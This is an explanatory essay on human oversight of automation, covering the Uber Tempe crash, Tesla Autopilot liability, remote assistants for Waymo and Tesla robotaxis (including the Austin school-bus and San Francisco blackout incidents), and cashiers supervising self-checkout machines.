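In the classic experiment on sustained attention, in the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines. Servicemen watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key when it jumped twice the usual distance, as it did 24 times an hour. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes when the crash occurred. Her task was harder in one respect, because Mackworth's men knew another signal would come within minutes, while she had already completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

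A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh came closer to the safety driver's situation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed. Participants caught only about a third of the failures when the system's reliability was constant, compared with about four fifths when it alternated between more and less reliable periods. When the gauges were their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. Monitoring therefore suffered mainly when people had other tasks, and a predictable system gave them little reason to check it. The NTSB cites this experiment among its evidence for *automation complacency*, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that seldom fails.

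Researchers have also measured how quickly drivers resume control, usually in simulators and usually after an alert. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in 2019. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and less time if the situation was urgent. Their times also varied more in conditions with slower averages.

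The spread of takeover times matters more for safety than the average, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take over in non-urgent situations. The median time was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6 seconds for those who had been reading, but the slowest responses took more than 20 seconds in both conditions. These drivers were free to take their time, so the figures don't show how fast they could have braked in an emergency, but they do show that allowing every driver only three seconds could be a serious design mistake.

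A safety driver gets no alert, so they must also use part of the available time to notice the hazard. Victor and colleagues tested this on a track in 2018. Seventy-six ordinary drivers supervised a car that drove almost faultlessly for about half an hour and then failed to respond to a stationary car or a rubbish bag in its lane. Twenty-one drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. These drivers seem to have seen the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it.

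A trained safety driver who sees a person in the road should do better than that. Still, the experiment suggests the NTSB was right to say only "likely," because Herzberg might still have died even if Vasquez had been watching.

### How Uber designed the job

Uber's procedures told safety drivers to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. They could work this way for up to four and a half hours before a required break. They also had to notice unusual events and record them on the tablet.

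When Vasquez started training in 2017, a second person sat in the passenger seat and did the recording on a laptop. That autumn Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators that the tablet had made recording easier and that using one person per car let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. At Uber, the second person had also helped keep watch and had presumably discouraged the driver from watching television.

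Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers but seldom reviewed the video, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it still identified 18 drivers from the video who had broken the ban on phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

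Finding eighteen cases with so little checking gave Uber good reason to think that its main safeguard was failing in other cars too, and random checks would have cost little. But the self-driving unit had no safety division or safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no background in safety. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

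### What happened to Vasquez and to Uber

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and withdrew its test cars from Arizona, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. The state's governor suspended Uber's permission to test there. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court can reduce to a misdemeanour if she completes her probation.

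One person has a criminal conviction for the crash, and she had no say over the braking software, the disabled Volvo system or the number of people in the car.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over its behavior, and so protects the technology's reputation. Elish traces the pattern through press coverage of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and of flight 447, where "human error" meant errors by operators and seldom by designers.

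Elish limits the claim to public blame rather than legal liability, and says it doesn't apply to every accident. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time the story came out, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form in the first days after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it.

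The Tempe crash fits that prediction well. Within days, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. By then, news sites were replaying the video of Vasquez looking down. The NTSB's preliminary report disclosed the software faults two months later.

The opposing view is that Vasquez had one clear duty and broke it. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, stressed in a statement attached to the report that she knew phones were forbidden in a moving car. Arizona law also bars drivers from watching a screen. The experiments on attention are grounds for excusing people who try to keep watching and fail, but not someone who streams a show. She also had more control than the word "limited" suggests, since she only had to see a person in the road and press the brake, whereas the copilots of flight 447 had to work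 out what was wrong with the aircraft.

That seems right, but Landsberg also called the crash predictable, and criticised Uber for not monitoring its cameras and the federal regulator for relying on voluntary safety guidance. The NTSB regards prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which an employer should plan for. Vasquez's guilt doesn't reduce Uber's responsibility for giving her a job that people predictably do badly and then not checking how she did it. Elish's concept fits how the criminal law distributed punishment in this case, but it fits less well if it implies that Vasquez did nothing wrong.

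### The Tesla verdict

In August 2025, a civil jury in Miami divided responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla. The case concerned Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires constant supervision by the driver. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while reaching for a dropped phone, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

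The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The jury concluded that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports.

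Tesla argued that it should not have to pay for what a distracted driver did. It also pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. In February 2026, a federal judge refused to set the verdict aside. Observers expected Tesla to appeal, so a higher court may still reduce or reverse the award.

Uber's position is arguably worse than Tesla's because Vasquez was Uber's employee, while McGee was Tesla's customer. An employer can choose its drivers, train them, watch them and limit their hours. But Uber settled, so no jury ever decided what percentage of the fault was Uber's.

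### Monitoring the driver's attention

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and cut time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

European rules now require something similar in ordinary cars. New models have needed a distraction warning since July 2024, and the European Union set a July 2026 deadline for all new cars. Above 50 km/h, the system must warn a driver who looks down for about three and a half seconds. In Tempe, such a warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact. To stop in time, Vasquez would have had half a second to look up, understand the danger and start braking hard. The warning would probably have come too late to prevent the collision, though she might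 have hit Herzberg at a lower speed.

The warnings would have been more useful earlier in the drive. The 26.5-second glance came more than 20 minutes before the crash, and a supervisor who received a report of it could have ordered the driver to stop. This kind of monitoring works best when someone other than the driver acts on the pattern, because a chime alone relies on a person who has already stopped paying attention.

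A camera also measures only where the driver is looking. The drivers in Victor's experiment who hit the obstacle would have passed such a check. A United Nations regulation on driver-assistance systems, in force since September 2024 in the countries that apply it, goes further and requires the car to stop itself if the driver ignores escalating warnings. That protects against a driver who has fallen asleep, but not against one who is watching the road and trusts the car too much.

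The United States has moved more slowly. Federal guidance from 2017 only encouraged developers of self-driving cars to consider whether driver monitoring was "reasonable and appropriate". After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require developers to submit safety assessments and to check that those assessments covered driver monitoring. As of 2025, no federal standard required attention monitoring in cars with partial automation.

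NHTSA has instead acted through recalls. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers, after the agency found that the existing checks might not prevent misuse. Four months later, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

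## Remote assistants for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have no driver whose attention could lapse, but the companies that run them employ people to help the cars from an office, sometimes on another continent. These workers respond when a car sends them a question. Their work counts as remote assistance because the car keeps driving itself while it waits for the answer and after it receives it.

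Until 2026 the public knew little about this work. On 3 February that year, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions to seven developers of self-driving vehicles, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* analyses their replies. The companies disagree about what the job resembles. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens the staff who help Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers in its letter to Markey, writing that dispatchers follow a flight from beginning to end while its agents do not continuously watch any car.

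### How a Waymo car gets an answer

Waymo's software sends a request when the situation is ambiguous, such as when traffic cones might be closing either of two lanes. It sometimes does so even when it could confidently proceed, which the company regards as an extra layer of safety. The request goes to an available agent from a shared pool who is certified for that type of question. Some questions are trivial, such as whether the car is clean, while others involve finding a way around an obstacle.

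The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the exchange as mainly questions and answers. In the case of the cones, the agent confirms which lane they close. In harder cases, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.

The software then checks the proposal against what its sensors detect, and can delay or reject it. In a Waymo video, the car waits to follow a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. The average exchange takes seconds, and the agent then returns to the pool to help another car. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits for an answer, and in the "vast majority" of cases, according to Waymo's letter, it solves it before an agent responds.

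If the connection fails, the car drives on to a suitable place and pulls over. It may also stop if its software determines that stopping is safest, even after an agent has given advice. If it cannot start again by itself, Waymo sends someone to drive it away.

A separate team in the United States deals with collisions, police officers and tow trucks. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had crossed quickly from between queuing cars. The car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked by itself. An agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later had the car move to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The child reported minor injuries. No remote worker could have helped in the second before the impact, and Waymo relies on its software alone to avoid collisions.

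Remote assistance avoids some of the problems that Bainbridge described. Agents don't have to watch a screen where nothing happens, and they get constant practice at their task. A slow answer usually only delays the trip, because the car can wait. But an agent who takes a request knows only what the cameras show about the street, the traffic and the last few minutes of the trip, and has seconds to understand the situation.

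Agents also can't help when the software fails to notice a problem or is confident in a wrong judgement. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after several had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. A car that does not recognise a closed ramp presumably sends no question about it.

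### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, gives its remote staff more power. They can change a car's path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, restart its systems and, as a last resort, drive it. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, the operator may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the software grants access, and the car may then go no faster than 10 mph.

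This is a fairly forgiving handover. The pilots of flight 447 had to take over an aircraft in mid-air, whereas Tesla's operator receives a car that has practically stopped, so the operator has time to look around before doing anything. Tesla allows the handover because a car in an awkward spot would otherwise have to wait for a police officer or an employee to come and move it.

The drawback of remote driving is the delay on the video link. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. With that delay, a car moving at 10 mph would travel about 1.3 metres before the operator saw a pedestrian step into the road, and the command to brake would take more time to reach the car. Tesla did not disclose its delays.

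Waymo says that it has never used remote driving. It does have a tool that lets specially trained agents prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road, at 2 mph and with the steering fixed at set angles. Nobody had used it outside training by February 2026. This is reassuring, since it suggests that cars seldom get stuck there, but it also means that the first agent to need the tool beside fast traffic will have used it only in training. Tesla's operators may be similarly inexperienced if remote driving is as rare as the company says.

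### What the companies disclosed

The replies to Markey allow a rough comparison. The delay in the table is the time data takes to travel one way between vehicle and office. It excludes the time a person needs to read and answer a request.

| Company | Where the remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
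| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100 to 140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 at worst |

Waymo was the only one of the seven with staff abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, though the company trains them in American road rules. Markey's office considers this an unnecessary risk, partly because of the longer delay. An extra tenth of a second would matter for remote driving, but it matters very little when an agent takes several seconds to read a question about a stationary car. The objection about licences seems stronger, since an agent may have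 to judge what a local sign or signal requires.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, although no agent is responsible for any particular car and some of the cars will be charging or parked.

All seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing, and added that the number of requests was not material because most resolve themselves. May Mobility argued that comparisons could mislead because companies measure such things differently. Motional instead reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022, and that the share has since fallen to about 6 per cent. This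 suggests its cars have learned to get around obstacles, but it does not show how often they still need a person, because the total number of interactions is unknown.

Based on the published figures, seventy agents on duty day and night provide 11,760 hours of work a week. In that time, Waymo's cars make over 400,000 paid trips and drive over four million miles. Even if the agents never paused, they could spend at most about 106 seconds per trip, or one hour for every 340 miles, so people are clearly not driving these cars remotely. But this is weak evidence about safety, because a trip that depends on a person for only five seconds can still go badly wrong if that person makes a mistake. Judging safety would require knowing how often an agent's answer changes what the car does, which Markey also asked, and how often the answer is wrong.

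### The school bus in Austin

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car went by, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and there were no crashes.

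The agent had to establish one fact about a stationary bus, in daylight and clear weather. The investigators have not yet explained the mistake. Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked an American licence or had received outdated video over a slow connection. Neither seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and the bus displayed its signals throughout the exchange. Moving the Philippine jobs to the United States would not have prevented this error.

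The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and "No" could answer either. It also leaves out what the car will do next. An agent who had to answer "May the car pass this bus?" might have looked longer. According to Waymo's letter, the company measures agents by handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage haste. If most such questions concern buses with their signals off, agents may also come to expect a "No", much as the students who classified blood cells missed more cancerous ones when these were rare. These explanations are conjecture until the NTSB finishes its work.

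Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous suggestions, but his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is most convincing when an agent proposes a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it. In Austin, the car may have followed the agent's advice because it had little to check it against. The agent told it whether the signals were active, which was what the software was uncertain about, and with no child in the way, the sensors may have detected nothing that conflicted with driving on.

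The agent's answer was in effect a false override, because the car had correctly stopped and then, after the reply, moved off when it should have waited. It is less certain that the car would have waited without the reply, since Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus, then moved off before it had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo updated the software and formally recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025. A month later, the agent's answer led to the same violation the update was meant to prevent.

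One possible safeguard is to require two agents to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. Both would be looking at the same images, so their mistakes would often coincide, and the joint error rate would be higher than the 0.04 per cent expected if each wrongly said "No" in 2 per cent of cases independently. It may be better to let the car leave only after it has detected the bus folding in its stop arms. The car would sometimes wait an extra minute behind a bus for no reason, but passing wrongly could kill a child.

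Waymo argues that human drivers are worse. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer pointed out that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that Austin's school district had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. On East Oltorf Street, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus did not belong to Waymo. The safety officer may be right, but Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a bus.

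On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the 2025 update had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. The number of other incidents that involved a remote agent is not public.

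### The blackout in San Francisco

In Austin the answer was wrong. In San Francisco a few weeks earlier, many answers came too late.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and turned off the traffic lights along several major corridors. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, the normal rule for human drivers, and in some cases to request a check by a person before crossing. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

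This time, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and their requests came in a spike. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo acknowledges that this created a backlog and that the delayed responses added to congestion in some places. Cars stalled and blocked intersections while they waited. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

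The cars already had the right rule for a dark signal, so most of these requests probably had the same answer, and an agent added very little by confirming again that a light was out. Checking was sensible for a single car on a normal day, when it took a few seconds. During the blackout, hundreds of cars sent requests to the same few agents, and the checks became a cause of the gridlock. Waymo has since begun to send its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross intersections more decisively, with fewer requests to agents.

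That is probably the right fix for traffic lights, but a car that requests help less often will make some mistakes that a person would have caught. For example, a person might notice a police officer directing traffic at a dark junction when the car does not.

The blackout also exposed a weakness in the fallback state. A stationary car is fairly safe for its passengers, but it may be an obstacle to everyone else. In an emergency it may be a serious one, since even a delay of a minute or two can matter a great deal to someone who is bleeding. In March 2026, a Waymo car in Austin held up an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

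### How many agents a fleet needs

The companies keep their request rates secret, so for illustration, suppose that each of Waymo's 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and that an agent takes 30 seconds to answer it. That makes 3,000 × 30 = 90,000 seconds of work an hour, which would keep 90,000 / 3,600 = 25 agents busy. With 70 on duty, the company appears to have more than enough agents.

If the rate rises to four requests per car, the cars send 200 requests a minute, which would take 100 agents to answer. Seventy agents can answer only 140 a minute, so the backlog grows by 60 every minute.

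| Requests per car per hour | Agents needed | Backlog after 10 minutes with 70 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 600 |

Waiting times change little as the load doubles, but somewhere between two and three requests per hour, the service goes from having spare capacity to falling steadily behind. A manager who watched only waiting times would get hardly any warning of this.

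The table ignores breaks and treats all agents as able to answer all questions, although they hold different certificates. It also assumes that requests arrive evenly and that every one needs an answer, although Waymo's cars resolve most of them on their own. Finally, it lets the backlog grow without limit. In reality, a waiting car cannot send another request, so the rate of new requests falls as more cars get stuck. The backlog stops growing when the moving cars send requests only as fast as the agents can answer them. Seventy agents answer 8,400 requests an hour, which is what 2,100 moving cars send at four requests per car. The other 900 cars, almost a third of the fleet, would be stopped, 70 of them with an agent and 830 in the queue, and each would wait about six minutes for its turn.

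A blackout in one city would affect only some of the 3,000 cars. If 1,000 were in that city and the other 2,000 kept sending one request an hour each, the agents could handle 6,400 requests an hour from the affected cars. They would fall behind once each of those cars asked for help more often than about every nine minutes. In a city with traffic lights on every other corner, a car could reach that rate by asking about only a small share of the lights it passed.

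Average load is a poor guide here because it doesn't show whether requests come separately or together. Cars in the same city share a power grid, weather and software, so they tend to need help at the same time. If they instead ran into trouble independently, the number of busy agents would vary around 25 with a standard deviation of about 5, the square root of 25, and a pool of 70 would almost never be fully occupied.

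Even a small correlation between cars makes the number of agents needed vary much more. Let N be the number of cars, p the probability that a given car needs an agent at a given moment, and ρ the correlation between any two cars' needs. The variance of the number of agents needed is N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]. With N = 3,000 and p = 1/120 (30 seconds in every hour), the average is 25 whatever the correlation. The standard deviation is 5 if ρ is zero, but almost 28 if ρ is 0.01, and a demand for more than 70 agents is then no longer very rare.

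A daily average would also hide the crisis. One hour at four times the normal load raises the day's average from 25 busy agents to about 28. Cars may be stranded for that hour, but the daily report will still show that the company had more than twice the staff it needed.

Hiring enough people for the worst hour would be expensive, since most of them would be idle the rest of the time. Zoox described a cheaper approach in its letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its staff are in real time and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, brings in more people or transfers requests to another centre. Reducing the fleet works best if the company does it early, because the cars can't easily get out of the way once the streets are jammed.

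### Advice or driving

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, considers remote assistants to be in effect drivers. The Austin case is good evidence for this view, because the agent in Michigan made a decision that a driver would normally make, and the car carried it out. A person behind the wheel who misread the bus's signals and drove on would have broken the law in the same way.

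SAE J3016, the engineering standard the industry relies on, also gives him some support. It defines the "dynamic driving task" to include recognising and classifying objects and events on the road. Deciding whether a vehicle is a school bus with active signals seems to be a clear example. But the standard also defines remote assistance as giving a vehicle information or advice, and the agent's "No" was information, so the two definitions overlap on the point in dispute.

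Waymo replies that its agents only advise the software, which makes the decisions. The software steers and brakes throughout, sends the requests for help and can reject the agent's advice. Waymo also had an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, spend several days at one of its centres in 2025, and the auditor concluded that the work met the industry's definition of remote assistance. The audit shows that Waymo follows the definition, but part of Koopman's complaint is that the definition is too narrow.

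Waymo is right that nobody in Michigan or the Philippines has continuous control of a car, as the ceiling of 106 seconds per trip confirms. Koopman is also right that, for some questions, the human answer determines whether the car does something dangerous. An agent who tells a car that a school bus has its signals off comes close to being a driver, unlike one who reports that the back seat is dirty. Waymo already sorts its requests by type and certifies agents for each, so a regulator could set stricter requirements for the few types in which a wrong answer can put someone at risk.

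However, calling the agents drivers might make them legally responsible for an error that the company helped to cause with an ambiguous question and a target for handling time. Waymo already withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. An agent in that position could well become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### Californian and federal rules

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles that distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. The California State Assembly (2026) describes the rules as the most significant change since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. A remote driver now needs a special permit, while a remote assistant needs only a valid driving licence and training. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing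 and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the DMV had originally proposed a permit for both. The final version is therefore closer to Waymo's view of the job.

The rules are firmer about response times. Companies must answer calls from police officers and firefighters within 30 seconds, and must direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official order, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. The provisions on emergency response took effect on 1 July. They address the kind of harm that the blackout caused, but only by speeding up responses to officials. A stranded car may still have to wait for a remote assistant.

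Companies must also report more to the state, including data on immobilised vehicles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This should show how often cars get stuck, which is arguably more useful than the number of requests, but it won't show how often an agent gives a wrong answer.

State Senator Dave Cortese's bill SB 1246, described in CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, proposed limiting how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor. A fixed ratio is easy to enforce but poorly suited to a shared pool of agents. One agent for every 43 cars may be enough on a quiet day but far too few in a blackout. Limiting how long a car may wait for an answer, including on the worst days, would address the danger more directly. SB 1246 has since become law. It allows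 local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). That threshold is long for a car blocking an ambulance. The law also requires stronger operator support from 2028, according to the same article.

The DMV can also restrict where a company drives. On 11 November 2026 it banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

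Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance when it reported on the companies' replies. NHTSA has set conditions for one company, Zoox, whose exemption expressly allows remote guidance and imposes training and reporting requirements. Otherwise, the agency collects crash reports and investigates defects after the event. The NTSB, which cannot make rules, plans to issue safety recommendations when it completes its inquiry into the Austin school buses. In January 2026, it expected the inquiry to take 12 to 14 months.

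## Supermarket staff who supervise self-checkout machines

At a self-checkout machine, shoppers scan, bag and pay for their own goods while an employee watches several machines and steps in when something goes wrong. Unlike Waymo's remote agents, this attendant can walk over and look at the problem, but also has to deal with the shopper in person. American retailers began trying self-checkout in the 1990s. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025) cites an industry estimate that 96 per cent of the country's grocery stores now offer it and that it handles 29 per cent of grocery transactions.

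### Alerts, and problems without an alert

Much of the attendant's job is assistance. The machine stops and alerts the attendant when the weight in the bagging area doesn't match the scanned item, when a payment fails, or when a shopper wants to remove something already scanned. In most states, alcohol triggers an approval prompt because the attendant has to check the shopper's age. The machine stays paused until the attendant responds, so a slow response delays the shopper but does little other harm.

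Other problems produce no alert. A shopper may leave meat at the bottom of the cart, scan only some of the drinks, or walk out without paying. The attendant has to notice this, often while helping someone else, or the store loses the goods. Retailers have added scales, cameras and image recognition to turn more of these cases into alerts, but the sensors also stop honest shoppers. A cashier in rural Pennsylvania told Moradi and colleagues that just moving an item around could disrupt the machine's weight check.

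Answering alerts also makes it harder to notice theft. According to a cashier at a large grocery chain, some thieves set off an alert at one machine to draw the attendant away from an accomplice at another.

An attendant who spots a theft may not be allowed to stop it. Stores tended to tell staff to report suspected thieves rather than confront them, because a thief might be armed. Gaube and colleagues list authority to act as one of the conditions for effective oversight, but employers have a good reason to withhold it in this case.

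### Interviews with 22 cashiers

Moradi and colleagues call self-checkout *pseudo-automation*, because it moves a task from an employee to an unpaid customer instead of automating it. The machine scans barcodes much as a staffed till does. The main difference is that the customer, rather than an employee, passes each item over the scanner.

The researchers interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 states to find out how self-checkout changes the work of the remaining staff. All had worked at both staffed tills and self-checkout. The first ten were recruited through a workers' rights organisation and an online forum for frustrated retail workers. Because these people might be unusually hostile to the machines, the researchers recruited the other twelve through a Facebook advertisement. They noticed no meaningful differences between the two groups. The MacArthur Foundation and the US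 National Science Foundation supported the work.

At staffed tills, the cashiers followed a routine of scanning, taking payment and wishing the customer a good day, but at self-checkout they usually met customers only after something had gone wrong. They also had to police customers, mostly with little training, and some customers reacted badly. One cashier described two confrontations that had happened on the day of her interview. In one, a shopper asked her to correct a mistake with some lemons, then swore at her when she pointed out two unpaid items in the bag.

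The cashiers had found ways to keep such encounters calm. Some blamed the machine even when they suspected theft. At a health-food store, staff would run after a customer who had left without paying and say that the card hadn't gone through. Others kept asking suspects helpful questions until they paid or left the goods behind. Moradi and colleagues call this *relational patchwork*, the work of repairing human relations that a technology has strained.

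An attendant who blames the machine when confronting a customer reverses Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system's failure. The excuse works because people know that self-checkout makes mistakes. Moradi and colleagues suggest that more accurate theft detection could make confrontations worse, because attendants could no longer plausibly blame the machine.

Staffed tills became harder work too, because customers with a few simple items tended to use the machines and those with full carts went to a cashier. If half of a store's customers buy 10 items and half buy 50, the average is 30. If four fifths of the small baskets then move to self-checkout, the average at the staffed tills rises to about 43. Some employers time their cashiers, who will then seem slower even if they scan each item as fast as before. The same can happen wherever a system takes the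 easy cases, and a manager who compares workers' speed or error rates before and after should allow for it.

Several cashiers preferred standing at self-checkout to lifting and bagging large orders, while others found the quiet spells boring. The interviews show what kinds of changes occur, but not how common they are, because the sample was only 22 volunteers. Nearly all the volunteers were still working as cashiers, so the interviews also provide little evidence about people who lost their jobs or quit.

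### What sets the workload

An attendant's workload depends partly on how many machines they watch. Cashiers in the study mentioned watching four, six or seven. In January 2026, a worker at a Vons supermarket told the city council of Costa Mesa, California, that she watched eight checkstands plus one more, three locked cases and the telephone, and also had to unlock carts. She counted "13 things", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Law regulating self-checkout stands in Costa Mesa advances* (2026). The union UFCW Local 324 says its members may also have to run a staffed till or clean up spills while supervising.

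The number of machines matters less if each one rarely needs help. The number of alerts depends on what customers buy, how well they know the machine and how strict its sensors are. A store can loosen the weight check so that attendants get fewer alerts, but then more unscanned goods get through. Alerts also cluster when the store is busy, as the driverless cars' requests did during the San Francisco blackout.

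Layout determines how much one attendant can see. Costa Mesa's ordinance requires stores to place the machines where employees and the police can observe them, according to Mondaq's *City Of Costa Mesa To Require Staffing For Self-Check Out*. Attendants also need time to watch, so rules about competing duties may matter as much as the number of machines.

### Interventions and losses

Retailers presumably know how often staff have to help at self-checkout machines, but they publish very little about it. The closest public figure is for a different technology, Amazon's Just Walk Out, which uses cameras and sensors to charge shoppers for what they take. As Moradi and colleagues recount, *The Information* reported in 2024 that about 1,000 workers in India had manually reviewed roughly 70 per cent of transactions in 2022. Amazon denied this and said the workers were labelling data to improve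 the system.

Figures on losses are easier to find, but they are also hard to use. *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* (Modica, 2025), a memo to the council of Long Beach, California, mentions a survey of 93 retailers in various countries that attributed 20 to 25 per cent of their total losses to self-checkout. The survey appears to be a 2022 study by the criminologist Adrian Beck for ECR Retail Loss, an industry group. The retailers' answers were largely estimates, because shops often cannot tell how missing stock left.

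The figure has also changed in retelling. According to LAist, Long Beach's ordinance attributes it to businesses in California and to theft alone. Self-checkout losses also include honest scanning mistakes, which a clearer machine would do more to prevent than a guard would.

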